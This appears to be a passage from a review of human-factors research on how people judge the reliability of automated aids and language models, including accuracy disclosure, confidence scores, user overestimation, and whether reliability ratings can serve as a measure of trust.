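The choice of figure did not significantly affect trust or how often students accepted alarms, but it greatly affected how often they accepted silences. Students who saw the hit and correct rejection rates checked the photographs much more often when the detector was silent. The extra checking lost them points on the tracking task without making them significantly better at detecting people, and their total scores were significantly lower than those of either other group.

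One explanation is that students took whatever figure they saw as the chance that a silence was right, and accepted silences more often when that figure was higher. With the weaker detector, the true chance was 92%, but a student who misread the correct rejection rate this way would have put it at 69%. Misreading can't fully explain the results, though. With the better detector, students who saw an overall accuracy of 90% accepted 80% of silences, while those who saw a correct rejection rate of 89% accepted only 60%. Perhaps people who have two numbers and can't see how to apply them prefer to check for themselves.

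Du and colleagues judge ideal behaviour by the predictive values, which is a doubtful standard. It implies that someone whose detector's silences are right 92% of the time should accept 92% of them. But if nothing distinguishes one silence from another, checking a random 8% of them will find only 8% of the missed targets, so checking is worth the effort either every time or never. In this task, a check after a silence from the weaker detector could gain at most 5 points in 2 cases out of 26, or about 0.4 points on average, and each switch between displays took half a second away from tracking. Accepting every silence was probably best. The students who saw predictive values came closest to this, and the comparison between the groups therefore still favours predictive values over hit and correct rejection rates.

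Every student saw some figure, so the experiment can't show whether any figure is better than none. Du and colleagues also suggest testing counts instead of percentages, because people reason more accurately with counts. A message such as "13 of its 24 alarms were real" is hard to mistake for a hit rate.

### More trust in an aid that is no better

Telling people an aid's false alarm rate can raise their trust in it even if their performance doesn't improve. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people looked for naval mines in sonar images. In two blocks of 100 images, half of which contained a mine, an automated system drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It was right on 83% of the images in each block, but it made 6 false alarms and 11 misses in one block and 12 false alarms and 5 misses in the other.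 One group heard the false alarm rate before each block and the other didn't. Neither group got feedback on its decisions during these blocks.

The informed group reported more trust in the system on a questionnaire, but the difference was modest and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Trust didn't differ significantly between high and low false alarm rates, and the informed participants were not significantly better at distinguishing mines from other objects.

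The wording of the instructions makes the increase in trust more surprising. Participants heard that the system would raise a false alarm on 12% or 24% of the trials, but these were percentages of the images without a mine. The rates across all trials were 6% and 12%. Anyone who took the instructions literally expected twice as many false alarms as there were, which should have lowered their opinion of the system. Knocton and colleagues suggest that people may trust a system more when they know its false alarm rate can change, because this tells them something about how it works. But the uninformed group had also heard that the rate could change. The informed participants may just have appreciated the openness.

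Hearing the figure did have one useful effect. Participants who hadn't heard it became readier to report a mine when the system raised more false alarms, although mines were no more common, while the informed participants' readiness hardly changed. Still, it's hard to call the informed participants' greater trust an improvement, because participants were right on 84% of images in their second block without the system, compared with 81% and 82% with its help.

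Disclosing overall accuracy has another weakness, because two equally accurate systems can leave different impressions. Kocielnik (2019) tested several ways of setting expectations for an AI scheduling assistant, including stating its accuracy. People perceived a version that avoided false positives as less accurate than one that avoided false negatives, even when their overall accuracy was the same. The effort needed to correct an error probably played a role. For example, it may be easier to dismiss an unwanted suggestion than to schedule a meeting that the assistant overlooked. The same accuracy figure, though true of both versions, would then seem too high to people who used the one that avoided false positives.

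### Disclosing the accuracy of machine-learning models

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on data they did not use to train it, so they have an accuracy figure to disclose. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied how such figures affect trust. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) cites their work as evidence that people trust a model more when they see that its accuracy is high. It also describes a 2024 study by Ahn and colleagues in which accuracy information increased trust significantly but had only a modest effect on performance.

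Behzad and colleagues' own experiment helps explain how telling people a model's accuracy can change their behaviour without improving their decisions much. The 272 participants read facts about a person in California, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000. A control group worked alone, and the other groups saw predictions from a model that was right in exactly 32 of the 40 cases. One of these other groups was also told at the start that the model was 80% accurate and what this meant. Everyone did ten practice cases first and got feedback after every decision.

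Participants who knew the model's accuracy had 31% higher odds of agreeing with it than those who saw only its predictions. The odds rose by about the same amount whether the model was right (32%) or wrong (33%), although the estimate for wrong predictions was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Average scores barely differed: 78.0% for people working alone, 79.0% for those who saw only the predictions, and 79.6% for those who also knew the accuracy.

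A general increase in agreement can't improve people's accuracy much here. Suppose people accept 88% of the model's correct predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. They are right in 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 40%, or 78.4%, of cases. If the odds of accepting go up by 31% for both kinds, people accept 91% of the correct predictions and 66% of the wrong ones, and their score rises to only 79.2%. Even someone who always agreed with the model would score 80%. To do better, people have to know which predictions to doubt. The two groups that saw a separate figure for each case scored around 82%.

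The participants also rated their trust in the model from 0 to 100, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. The stated accuracy therefore affected behaviour but not reported trust, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found with phishing emails. This may be partly because participants rated their trust only at the end, after 50 cases with feedback, when all of them had seen how often the model was right. Many of their decisions came earlier, when the stated figure should have mattered more. Each participant also made 40 decisions but gave only one trust rating, so a small effect was easier to detect in the decisions.

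### Aids that rarely fail

People can learn from experience that an 80% figure is wrong, because they soon see many errors. This is much harder with very reliable automation. If an aid is right 99% of the time, about 60% of people will see no error in 50 uses. If it is right 99.9% of the time, 95% will see none. Someone who has seen no errors in 50 uses has little way of knowing which aid they have, although one makes ten times as many errors as the other.

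What people have heard about such an aid therefore matters much more. If they treat a stated figure as worth 100 trials of experience, as in the example above, it still makes up two thirds of their estimate after 50 uses. An operator who uses the aid once a day could keep believing a false claim of 99.9% reliability for months, and the first error would not disprove it.

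## When do people overestimate a system instead?

People tend to overestimate a system when they can't tell that it has made a mistake. In most experiments that find underestimation, participants learn the correct answer after every trial, so they notice each error. Someone who asks a language model a question often gets a fluent explanation they can't check, so they may never learn if it was wrong.

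### Confidence in language models' answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' accuracy. Most of the 122 participants in the main experiment lacked specialist knowledge. Each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. One group saw answers from GPT-3.5 and another saw answers from PaLM2, both to multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. A third group saw GPT-4o mini's answers to trivia questions. The researchers do not mention giving participants feedback on whether the answers were right. They also recorded the probability each model assigned to its own answer, called its internal confidence, but did not show it to participants.

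UC Irvine (2025) announced the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with the summary that people generally overestimate the accuracy of these models. The size of the overestimate is harder to determine because the main measure, calibration error, counts ratings that were too low as well as ratings that were too high. Steyvers and colleagues sorted the ratings into bins, compared the average rating in each bin with the proportion of those answers that were right, and averaged the sizes of the differences. The calibration error for GPT-3.5 was 26.4 points.

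A supplementary measure, the overconfidence error, allows a rough calculation of the average overestimate. It counts only the bins where ratings were too high, and multiplies each difference by the bin's average rating. Since a rating can't exceed 100%, this can only make the differences smaller. The overconfidence error for GPT-3.5 was 22.0 points, so overestimates made up at least 22.0 of the 26.4 points and underestimates at most 4.4. On average, people therefore overestimated GPT-3.5 by between 17.6 and 26.4 points. The last column of the table shows the results of the same calculation for the other models.

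| Model | Accuracy on the questions used | Accuracy on the larger set they came from | Calibration error of the model's own confidence | Calibration error of people's ratings | People's average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 63% | 10.4 | 26.4 | 18 to 26 points |
| PaLM2 | 50% | 51% | 15.4 | 29.1 | 17 to 29 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 85% | 14.1 | 16.5 | 0 to 17 points |

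The evidence for overestimation is therefore strong for the two older models and weak for GPT-4o mini. The choice of questions can also affect the result, because the researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence and so included an unusually large share of hard ones. Someone who correctly believed that GPT-4o mini gets 85% of the full set of trivia questions right, and gave that rating every time, would have overestimated it by 22 points in this experiment. The selection can't explain the result for PaLM2, which was about as accurate on the selected questions as on the full set.

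People were also bad at telling which answers were wrong. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, participants had rated the correct one higher about 59% or 60% of the time for each model. Guessing would give 50%, and the models' internal confidence gave 75% to 78%. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers on it.

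These ratings concern single answers, and their average may differ from the same person's estimate of the model's overall accuracy. Someone might find each explanation 75% convincing and still estimate that the model gets about 60% of questions right. In most experiments with laboratory aids, participants are asked about overall reliability. People may therefore appear to overestimate language models and underestimate laboratory aids partly because they were asked different questions.

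### Long and confident explanations

In a further experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while responses that gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it were about nine words long. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, apparently because they treated length as a sign of quality, but they were no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

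The researchers also instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, regardless of their internal confidence. These phrases strongly affected people's ratings. When the researchers kept only the ratings of answers where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, the calibration error fell to 15.0 points for GPT-3.5, 22.5 for PaLM2 and 11.1 for GPT-4o mini.

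This probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. The error for GPT-3.5 averaged 20.3 points across all the cut-offs they tried, which is still an improvement. Shorter explanations might also have lowered people's confidence, but the errors for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 fell by similar amounts in another experiment that did not vary length.

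Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why models sound more certain than their internal confidence warrants. One is that developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people prefer long, detailed ones. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

People can still overestimate a model after asking how confident it is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that commercially available models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. If users take a model's stated confidence at face value, they will overestimate it most on hard tasks, where they are least able to correct it.

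### Errors that users don't notice

An experiment with extremely bad advice shows that feedback matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The questions were hard enough that a separate group of students got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

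When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. Participants tended to rely heavily on the model from the start and relied on it less only when they had evidence that it was inaccurate.

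Jones and colleagues measured persuasion, so these percentages are not estimates of accuracy. But people who follow an always-right and an always-wrong adviser about equally often have evidently not learned which is which. Without feedback, people can still judge an adviser by how often the adviser agrees with them, as a model in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) assumes. Agreement may have been useless as a guide here. Participants had answered two of the first four questions correctly, and if they had answered the other two incorrectly, both advisers would have agreed with them twice.

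People who judge a system by how often it agrees with them can also overestimate it. In a two-choice task, the rate of agreement exceeds the system's accuracy if the system is wrong on more than half of the questions the user gets wrong. Suppose a user answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and a system answers 80 correctly. If 18 of the system's 20 errors fall on questions the user also gets wrong, they agree on 86 questions, so the user overestimates the system's accuracy by six percentage points. Language models may well repeat some popular misconceptions, because they learn from text written by people.

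Often the user has no opinion of their own and counts an answer as correct unless something looks wrong. This can turn underestimation into overestimation even if the user's attitude to errors stays the same. Suppose a system is right with probability *p*, the user notices a fraction *d* of its errors, and each noticed error counts double, as in the earlier example of a bias against machines. The user notices errors on a share *x* = *d*(1 − *p*) of all trials and counts the rest as successes, so the estimate settles at

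(1 − *x*) / (1 − *x* + 2*x*) = (1 − *x*) / (1 + *x*).

| Actual reliability | All errors noticed | Half noticed | A quarter noticed | None noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| 80% | 67% | 82% | 90% | 100% |
| 60% | 43% | 67% | 82% | 100% |

A user who notices every error underestimates all three systems, while a user who notices a quarter of the errors overestimates all three, the worst one by the largest margin. The same person could therefore underestimate a laboratory aid and overestimate a chatbot.

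An image recognition experiment provides some evidence that drawing attention to a system's errors lowers estimates of its accuracy. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants reviewed a system's results over three rounds and estimated its accuracy after each. Those who gave the system feedback made lower estimates, relative to its actual accuracy, than those who only reviewed the results. Responding to errors may have made the errors more memorable. People who correct a system may also feel that it needs a lot of correcting.

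Users can miss errors because they have stopped looking for them. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a mathematical analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. One reason is verification bias, which arises when people learn the truth only about the cases they choose to check. Someone who thinks highly of a system checks it less, finds fewer errors, and has no reason to change their mind, while someone who thinks poorly of it keeps checking and will find out if they are wrong. Outside the laboratory, overestimates may therefore last longer than underestimates, even though feedback after every trial would correct both.

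People may also see few failures because they have used a system only for tasks it does well. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimated AI agents' performance relative to their own. They also expected an agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. Someone who has watched a language model write good letters may expect it to be as good at tax law. Their estimate could be accurate for the tasks they have seen but much too high for a new one.

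### Confidence shown with each answer

Some systems display a confidence score with each answer, which helps users identify the answers to doubt if the scores are accurate. When the scores are too high, users may overestimate how reliable the answers are, and most don't notice the problem without help.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI showed confidence scores that averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 26% of the people in the 80% group recognised that the scores were too high. This group adopted the AI's advice more often than the group with accurate scores (70% of the time compared with 57%), but the advice improved their accuracy less (by 7 percentage points compared with 12).

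In a second experiment, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on each answer and on its overall performance. About three quarters then recognised both overconfidence and underconfidence in the AI's scores. But participants trusted the predictions of both the overconfident and the underconfident AI less than in the first experiment, while trust in the well-calibrated AI barely differed, even though all three were equally accurate. Learning that an AI is underconfident should, if anything, make people think better of its predictions than its scores suggest. Participants seem to have concluded that an AI with wrong scores also gives wrong answers.

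In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. The high and low labels fitted the advice in eight cases, where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and were misleading in seven. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points when the label fitted and by 2 points when it did not. They were more likely to give up a correct answer for wrong advice when that advice was labelled high confidence.

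The high and low confidence labels were right in only eight of 15 cases, little better than chance. Yet participants rated the usefulness of the advice at 2.48 on a four-point scale when the AI's confidence was high and 1.87 when it was low. Whether the label was right made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09).

People can learn to correct for inaccurate confidence scores if they get feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, then a simulated AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. Participants decided whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether it was. There were in fact equal numbers of dots in each colour, so only the score was informative. In one condition the scores were too high, and the best policy was to believe the AI only when its score exceeded 75%.

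In that condition, participants initially accepted 62% of the AI's wrong judgements as correct. By the last ten of 50 trials they accepted 19%, and the accuracy of their own decisions had risen from 55% to 87%. They did about as well when the confidence scores were accurate or too low. Some also learned that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, but 44% of those in this condition did not.

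Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a version of the log-odds formula used earlier for distorted percentages. If the AI displays confidence *c*, the participant puts the chance *v* that it is right at

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the participant's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to its confidence. Both change from trial to trial by a kind of delta rule. A participant with the average starting values, 0.60 for *b* and 0.69 for *w*, would think that a judgement with 70% confidence had a 77% chance of being right. When the confidence scores were inflated, only about a quarter of such judgements were right.

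This participant could have known that the AI was right half the time and still have overestimated that judgement by about 50 points. People who know a system's average reliability can therefore still overestimate individual answers. Participants also somewhat overestimated the AI on average. In the condition with accurate scores, they judged it correct on about 60% of the first ten trials and 54% of the last ten, when the true rate was 50%.

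The task was unusually favourable to learning because feedback was immediate and an ideal observer could have used the score to judge whether the AI was correct with 97% accuracy. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered hard medical questions with a language model, and displaying the model's uncertainty did not significantly change their accuracy or their opinion of the system. Participants got 66% right without an uncertainty display and between 62% and 65% with one.

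High confidence can even make people less willing to follow a system. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people a fictitious AI's verdicts on whether written statements were true. People departed more from verdicts given with higher confidence, especially when the verdict was that a statement was a lie. They may have disliked accusing someone on the basis of an AI's verdict, and they also overestimated their own ability to detect lies. Rejecting a confident verdict therefore doesn't necessarily mean they thought it was less likely to be correct.

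### Do people still overestimate newer models?

Steyvers and colleagues tested models that are now old, and the gap they found depends on the models' accuracy as well as people's ratings. People rated GPT-3.5's answers at roughly 70% to 80% on average. If they gave the same ratings to a model that got 95% of the questions right, they would underestimate it by 15 to 25 points. The smaller error for GPT-4o mini fits this pattern, but that group also answered a different kind of question, so the comparison doesn't show that better models reduce overestimation.

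Ratings of a model's reliability may rise along with its accuracy. People who hear about impressive new models may expect more of them, and newer models may write more convincing explanations. The remaining errors tend to be on hard questions, where users are less likely to notice them. People could therefore underestimate a model on easy questions and overestimate it on hard ones, while the average error in their estimates stays close to zero.

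Qi and Wang use a mathematical model to show why overestimation could still matter as systems improve. In the model, a worker who overestimates a system puts less effort into each project to complete more of them. Over some range of improvement, the loss of effort can outweigh the gain from the better system, so the worker and system together do worse than before. If the worker underestimates the system, improvements still help, but more slowly. The model is not based on data, and whether this happens in practice depends on how people's beliefs change as systems improve.

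### Following advice without overestimating it

Following wrong advice doesn't prove overestimation, because always agreeing with an aid can be the best policy, as in the experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues. In the multiple-choice experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time, although the models were right only about half the time. When participants chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always following the model. Improving the wording of the explanations made participants' ratings more accurate but didn't improve their answers, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

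How often people accept wrong advice can also change with the design of the task. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to predict whether students would graduate, with advice from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Participants who had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's prediction accepted more of its wrong advice than those who saw the prediction immediately, but answering first had no direct effect on the trust they reported.

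People might also accept an answer unchecked because they expect to save time. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimated the time and effort AI saves on simple tasks. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people expected AI help to save time on most tasks, but it made difficult tasks about 26 seconds faster and easy ones no faster. Someone who overestimates the time saved may use a language model too often even if they know exactly how often it is wrong.

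## Can a reliability rating stand in for a measure of trust?

A reliability rating can stand in for a measure of trust when an experimenter wants to know which of two aids people trust more and the aids differ mainly in how often they are right. It works less well when something else about the aid or the task changes, because people can then trust an aid more or less without changing their estimate of its reliability. Most experiments that collected both reliability and trust ratings had other aims, so the evidence is indirect.

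### Why experimenters use the proxy

A rating of perceived reliability is an attractive substitute for a measure of trust because it takes one question, participants can answer it after every trial, and experimenters can compare the answer with the automation's actual reliability. Trust questionnaires take much longer. The Human-Computer Trust scale by Madsen and Gregor has 25 items, so a participant who filled it in after each of 100 trials would give 2,500 answers.

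People can rate their trust with one question, so speed is a weak reason to ask about reliability instead. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 people marked their trust on a line after each of 40 trials. The researchers admit that one item may miss parts of trust that a longer questionnaire covers. A single question about reliability has the same weakness, and it doesn't mention trust. Its main advantage is that the answer can be compared with the automation's actual reliability.

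Wiegmann and colleagues set a precedent in 2001 when they put "users' trust and reliance" in their subtitle but collected ratings of the aid's reliability and of confidence. Sanchez, who asked about both trust and reliability, describes perceived reliability as "another way to measure perceptions of the human about the automation". He also argues the reverse, that trust "serves as an indicator of the perceived reliability of an automated system". Either rating can indicate the other only if the two are correlated.

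Using a reliability rating as a proxy for trust has some support in Lee and See's theory, in which people's beliefs about an aid shape their trust in it. But in their theory, trust draws on information about what the automation does, how it works, and why its designers built it. A reliability rating covers only part of what the automation does.

### What would validate the proxy?

To validate a reliability rating as a measure of trust, a researcher would have to show that it rises and falls with a trust rating, both within the same person and across conditions. Manipulations should also affect the two ratings in the same way, even when they leave the aid's reliability unchanged, and both ratings should predict the same behaviour.

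Group averages alone cannot show whether a reliability rating can stand in for a measure of trust. In the invented data in the following table, three groups of four people use aids of different reliability, and each person estimates the aid's reliability and rates their trust from 0 to 100.

| Actual reliability | Four people's estimates (%) | The same people's trust | Average estimate | Average trust |
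|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50, 50, 60, 60 | 35, 45, 35, 45 | 55% | 40 |
| 75% | 65, 65, 75, 75 | 50, 60, 50, 60 | 70% | 55 |
| 90% | 80, 80, 90, 90 | 65, 75, 65, 75 | 85% | 70 |

The average reliability and trust ratings are perfectly correlated across groups, since both rise by 15 points from one group to the next. Within each group, however, the two ratings are unrelated. In the 60% group, the two people who answered "50%" gave trust ratings of 35 and 45, and so did the two who answered "60%". A researcher therefore couldn't use people's reliability estimates to guess which users of the same aid trust it more.

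If the researcher pools all 12 people, the correlation is 0.86, which looks like strong support for the proxy. A pooled correlation mixes the relationship between groups with the relationship inside them:

*r* = √(*ab*) *g* + √((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)) *w*.

Here *a* is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from differences between groups, *b* is the same share for trust, *g* is the correlation between the group averages, and *w* is the correlation within groups. In the invented example, *a* and *b* are both 0.86, *g* is 1 and *w* is 0, so the whole correlation comes from the experimenter's choice of three very different aids.

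Even a correlation within groups doesn't show that the ratings move together within a person. Suppose Ann estimates an aid's reliability at 90% and rates her trust at 60, while Ben estimates 70% and rates his trust at 80. The person with the higher estimate has the lower trust. But if both of each person's ratings drop by ten points whenever the aid makes an error, changes in the estimates match changes in trust exactly. An experimenter who wants to follow trust over a session needs the ratings to move together within each person, whereas one who wants to identify people who trust an aid too much needs them to agree across people.

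It is also unclear how high the correlation should be. Random error in the answers lowers it. If trust ratings given twice in quick succession correlated at 0.8, and repeated reliability estimates did too, trust ratings and reliability estimates could not be expected to correlate with each other at more than 0.8, even if they measured the same thing. But people who answer two similar questions on the same screen may repeat their first answer, which raises the correlation. Experimenters could reduce this problem by asking the questions on different trials.

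### What did studies with both ratings find?

The clearest figure comes from Sanchez's experiment with a simulated farm vehicle, which 120 younger and older adults drove for an hour. A collision avoidance system warned them of deer. It was right in 229 of 240 periods of 15 seconds each, or 95.4% of the time. At the end, the participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and estimated the system's reliability as a percentage. The correlation was 0.54. (Sanchez's discussion calls the relationship non-significant, but his table of correlations marks it as significant at the 1% level.)

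A correlation of 0.54 means that the reliability and trust ratings share about 29% of their variance. If random error limits the observed correlation to 0.8, the underlying correlation is about 0.54/0.8, or 0.68. The two ratings are clearly related, but someone's reliability rating is only a rough guide to their trust.

The figure pools 12 groups of ten people. The groups differed in age, in the type of error the system made, and in when the errors occurred. Based on Sanchez's analysis of variance, differences between the groups account for about 46% of the variance in trust and 26% of the variance in the estimates. If the group averages for the two ratings were perfectly correlated, the formula above would put the correlation within groups at about 0.30, and a weaker correlation between the averages would make it higher. Some of the agreement between the ratings is therefore found among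 people in the same group. Each person gave the ratings only once, so the experiment cannot show whether a person's trust and estimate change together.

In *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, Oduor (2006) measured perceived reliability as part of trust. Ninety students each played the mayor of a simulated San Francisco and tried to improve the city's health with suggestions from an aid. Half the students had an aid whose suggestions each had a 75% chance of being good, and the others had one with a 25% chance. The aid presented its reasoning as text, as a diagram, or not at all.

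The students filled in the Human-Computer Trust scale after a practice session in which the aid was always right, and again after the first block of the experiment. The scale has five parts, each with five statements rated from 1 to 5. The table shows the average change in each part, calculated from Oduor's figures for the separate groups.

| Part of the trust scale | Less reliable aid | More reliable aid | Extra drop with the less reliable aid |
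|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived reliability | −0.64 | −0.34 | 0.30 |
| Understandability | −0.43 | −0.20 | 0.23 |
| Technical competence | −0.50 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| Faith | −0.45 | −0.32 | 0.14 |
| Personal attachment | −0.44 | −0.33 | 0.11 |

The aid's reliability significantly affected only perceived reliability, and barely so (*p* = 0.05). The display of the aid's reasoning significantly affected understandability, which was best maintained with the text, and personal attachment, which was best maintained with the diagram. A researcher who had asked only about reliability would have missed both of these effects.

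But the results don't show that perceived reliability behaves differently from the rest of the scale when an aid gets worse. All five parts dropped further with the less reliable aid. The standard error of the extra drop in perceived reliability is about 0.15, so the differences between the parts' extra drops could easily be due to chance.

According to Oduor's abstract, students' perception of the aid's reliability directly influenced their trust. Correlating perceived reliability with the total trust score would be a poor test of this, because perceived reliability is one of the five parts added to get that score. Even if the five parts were uncorrelated and had equal variance, each would correlate at 1/√5, or about 0.45, with their sum. A fair test would correlate perceived reliability with the other four parts.

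Madsen and Gregor found a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 for their 25-item scale. This statistic measures how consistently people answer a set of items, but it also rises with the number of items. For a scale of this length, an alpha of 0.94 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.39 between any two items. The items are related, but too weakly for one to replace the rest.

Neither of these studies tracked the two ratings from trial to trial. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) uses data from an earlier experiment that did. In that experiment, 39 people controlled four simulated drones that detected threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. After each of 100 trials, they rated the drones' reliability, their trust, and their confidence. The data include nearly 4,000 pairs of trust and reliability ratings, enough to calculate how closely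 the two correlate within each person.

Guo and Yang instead aimed to predict trust from the drones' record. Their model uses only the trust ratings, but trust in the model behaves much like a reliability estimate. The model works like the counting model described earlier, except that a failure can count for more than a success, as Guo and Yang found it did for most people. When failures count for more, trust settles below the aid's true reliability, just as reliability estimates do when people give errors extra weight.

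The model's typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, so people's trust in this task mostly followed the drones' record. This gives some support to the proxy, but the model's accuracy also came partly from using each person's own earlier trust ratings, since trust usually changes little from one trial to the next. The drones' record was also the main thing that changed during the experiment. If the drones' errors had suddenly become more dangerous, a model that only counts successes and failures could not have predicted the effect on trust.

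In the model, perceived reliability could also be a good proxy for ranking aids by trust but a poor measure of how much people trust them. For example, failures might count 2.5 times as much as successes in a person's trust, but only 1.5 times as much in their reliability estimates.

| Actual reliability | Reliability estimate settles at | Trust settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 61% | 48 |
| 80% | 73% | 62 |
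| 90% | 86% | 78 |

The three aids rank in the same order on both ratings, but the trust ratings are 7 to 13 points lower than the reliability estimates. A researcher who used the estimates as trust scores would overestimate trust in all three aids.

In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) also collected both ratings repeatedly. They showed people recordings of a simulated self-driving car passing through ten intersections. After each intersection, participants rated their trust and the car's reliability. They had read a definition of trust based on Lee and See's before they started, which should have made them less likely to treat the two questions as the same. In a "low reliability" stop, the car braked hard close to the stop line, while in a "high reliability" stop it slowed down smoothly.

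Liu and colleagues used the trust ratings to sort participants into a "confident" and a "skeptical" group, and left the reliability ratings out of this analysis. The skeptical participants began with less trust and lost it faster after a bad stop. If they rated the car's reliability the same as the confident group did, a study that used reliability ratings as a proxy for trust could not have told the two groups apart.

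### How strongly does trust respond to reliability?

People generally trust more reliable aids more, but the size of the difference depends on how researchers measure trust. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, people chose which of two pictures they had seen before, got advice from an aid, and chose again. They knew that the aid was imperfect but not how reliable it was. They rated their trust after every trial and filled in two questionnaires at the end, one by Jian and colleagues and one by Muir and Moray. The table shows average trust on scales from 0 to 100.

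| Actual reliability | Single rating after the last trial | Questionnaire by Jian and colleagues | Questionnaire by Muir and Moray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 57 | 51 | 53 |
| 80% | 74 | 54 | 56 |
| 90% | 82 | 65 | 72 |
| Rise per point of reliability | 1.32 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The last row comes from a regression that controls for people's general tendency to trust machines. All three measures rose with reliability, which supports using a reliability rating to rank aids. But the single rating rose mostly between 70% and 80%, and the questionnaires mostly between 80% and 90%. A different group of people used each aid, so some of this unevenness is probably chance. Still, each person completed all three measures within minutes, so group differences cannot explain why the measures disagree.

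This complicates validation, because perceived reliability might agree with one measure of trust but not another. The experiment didn't include a percentage estimate of the aid's reliability, so it can't show which measure it would have resembled most.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, also found that trust rose with reliability. Each of their 193 participants chose between uninhabited vehicles for a series of missions, with advice from an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. The researchers did not set out to measure perceived reliability.

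A reliability rating would have been hard to interpret in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment. They counted the aid as reliable on a trial only if it recommended the right vehicle and gave accurate information about it. The aid could therefore recommend the right vehicle but still count as unreliable because of a faulty calculation. A participant who judged the aid only by its recommendations could correctly rate its reliability above the experimenters' figure of 65%. The main advantage of using a reliability rating as a proxy for trust is that it can be compared with a true value, but that advantage is lost if participants and experimenters count different things.

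### When do trust and reliability come apart?

Sanchez's experiment provides the best evidence that trust can change while perceived reliability stays much the same. For half the participants, 10 of the system's 11 errors were false alarms, and for the other half, 10 were misses. The group with mostly false alarms trusted the system more, by about three quarters of a point on the seven-point scale. The two groups' reliability estimates differed by only about two percentage points, a difference well within what chance could produce.

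The difference in trust makes sense given how much checking each kind of error required. Participants had to press a key to look outside for deer. To catch false alarms, they needed to look only during the 60 periods with an alarm, but to catch misses, they needed to look during the 180 periods without one. An aid that requires three times as much checking is less helpful, even if it makes the same number of errors, so people should trust it less if trust is the attitude that an aid will help them reach a goal.

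This result needs some caution because the experiment could not rule out a difference of up to about six points in the reliability estimates. Sanchez also notes that earlier studies disagree on whether misses or false alarms damage trust more. In a smaller comparison between students and people with farming experience, the type of error did not significantly affect trust.

The timing of the errors affected the two ratings more similarly. On average, participants rated both trust and reliability lower when all 11 errors came in the second half hour. Among the younger adults, however, only the trust ratings differed significantly with timing.

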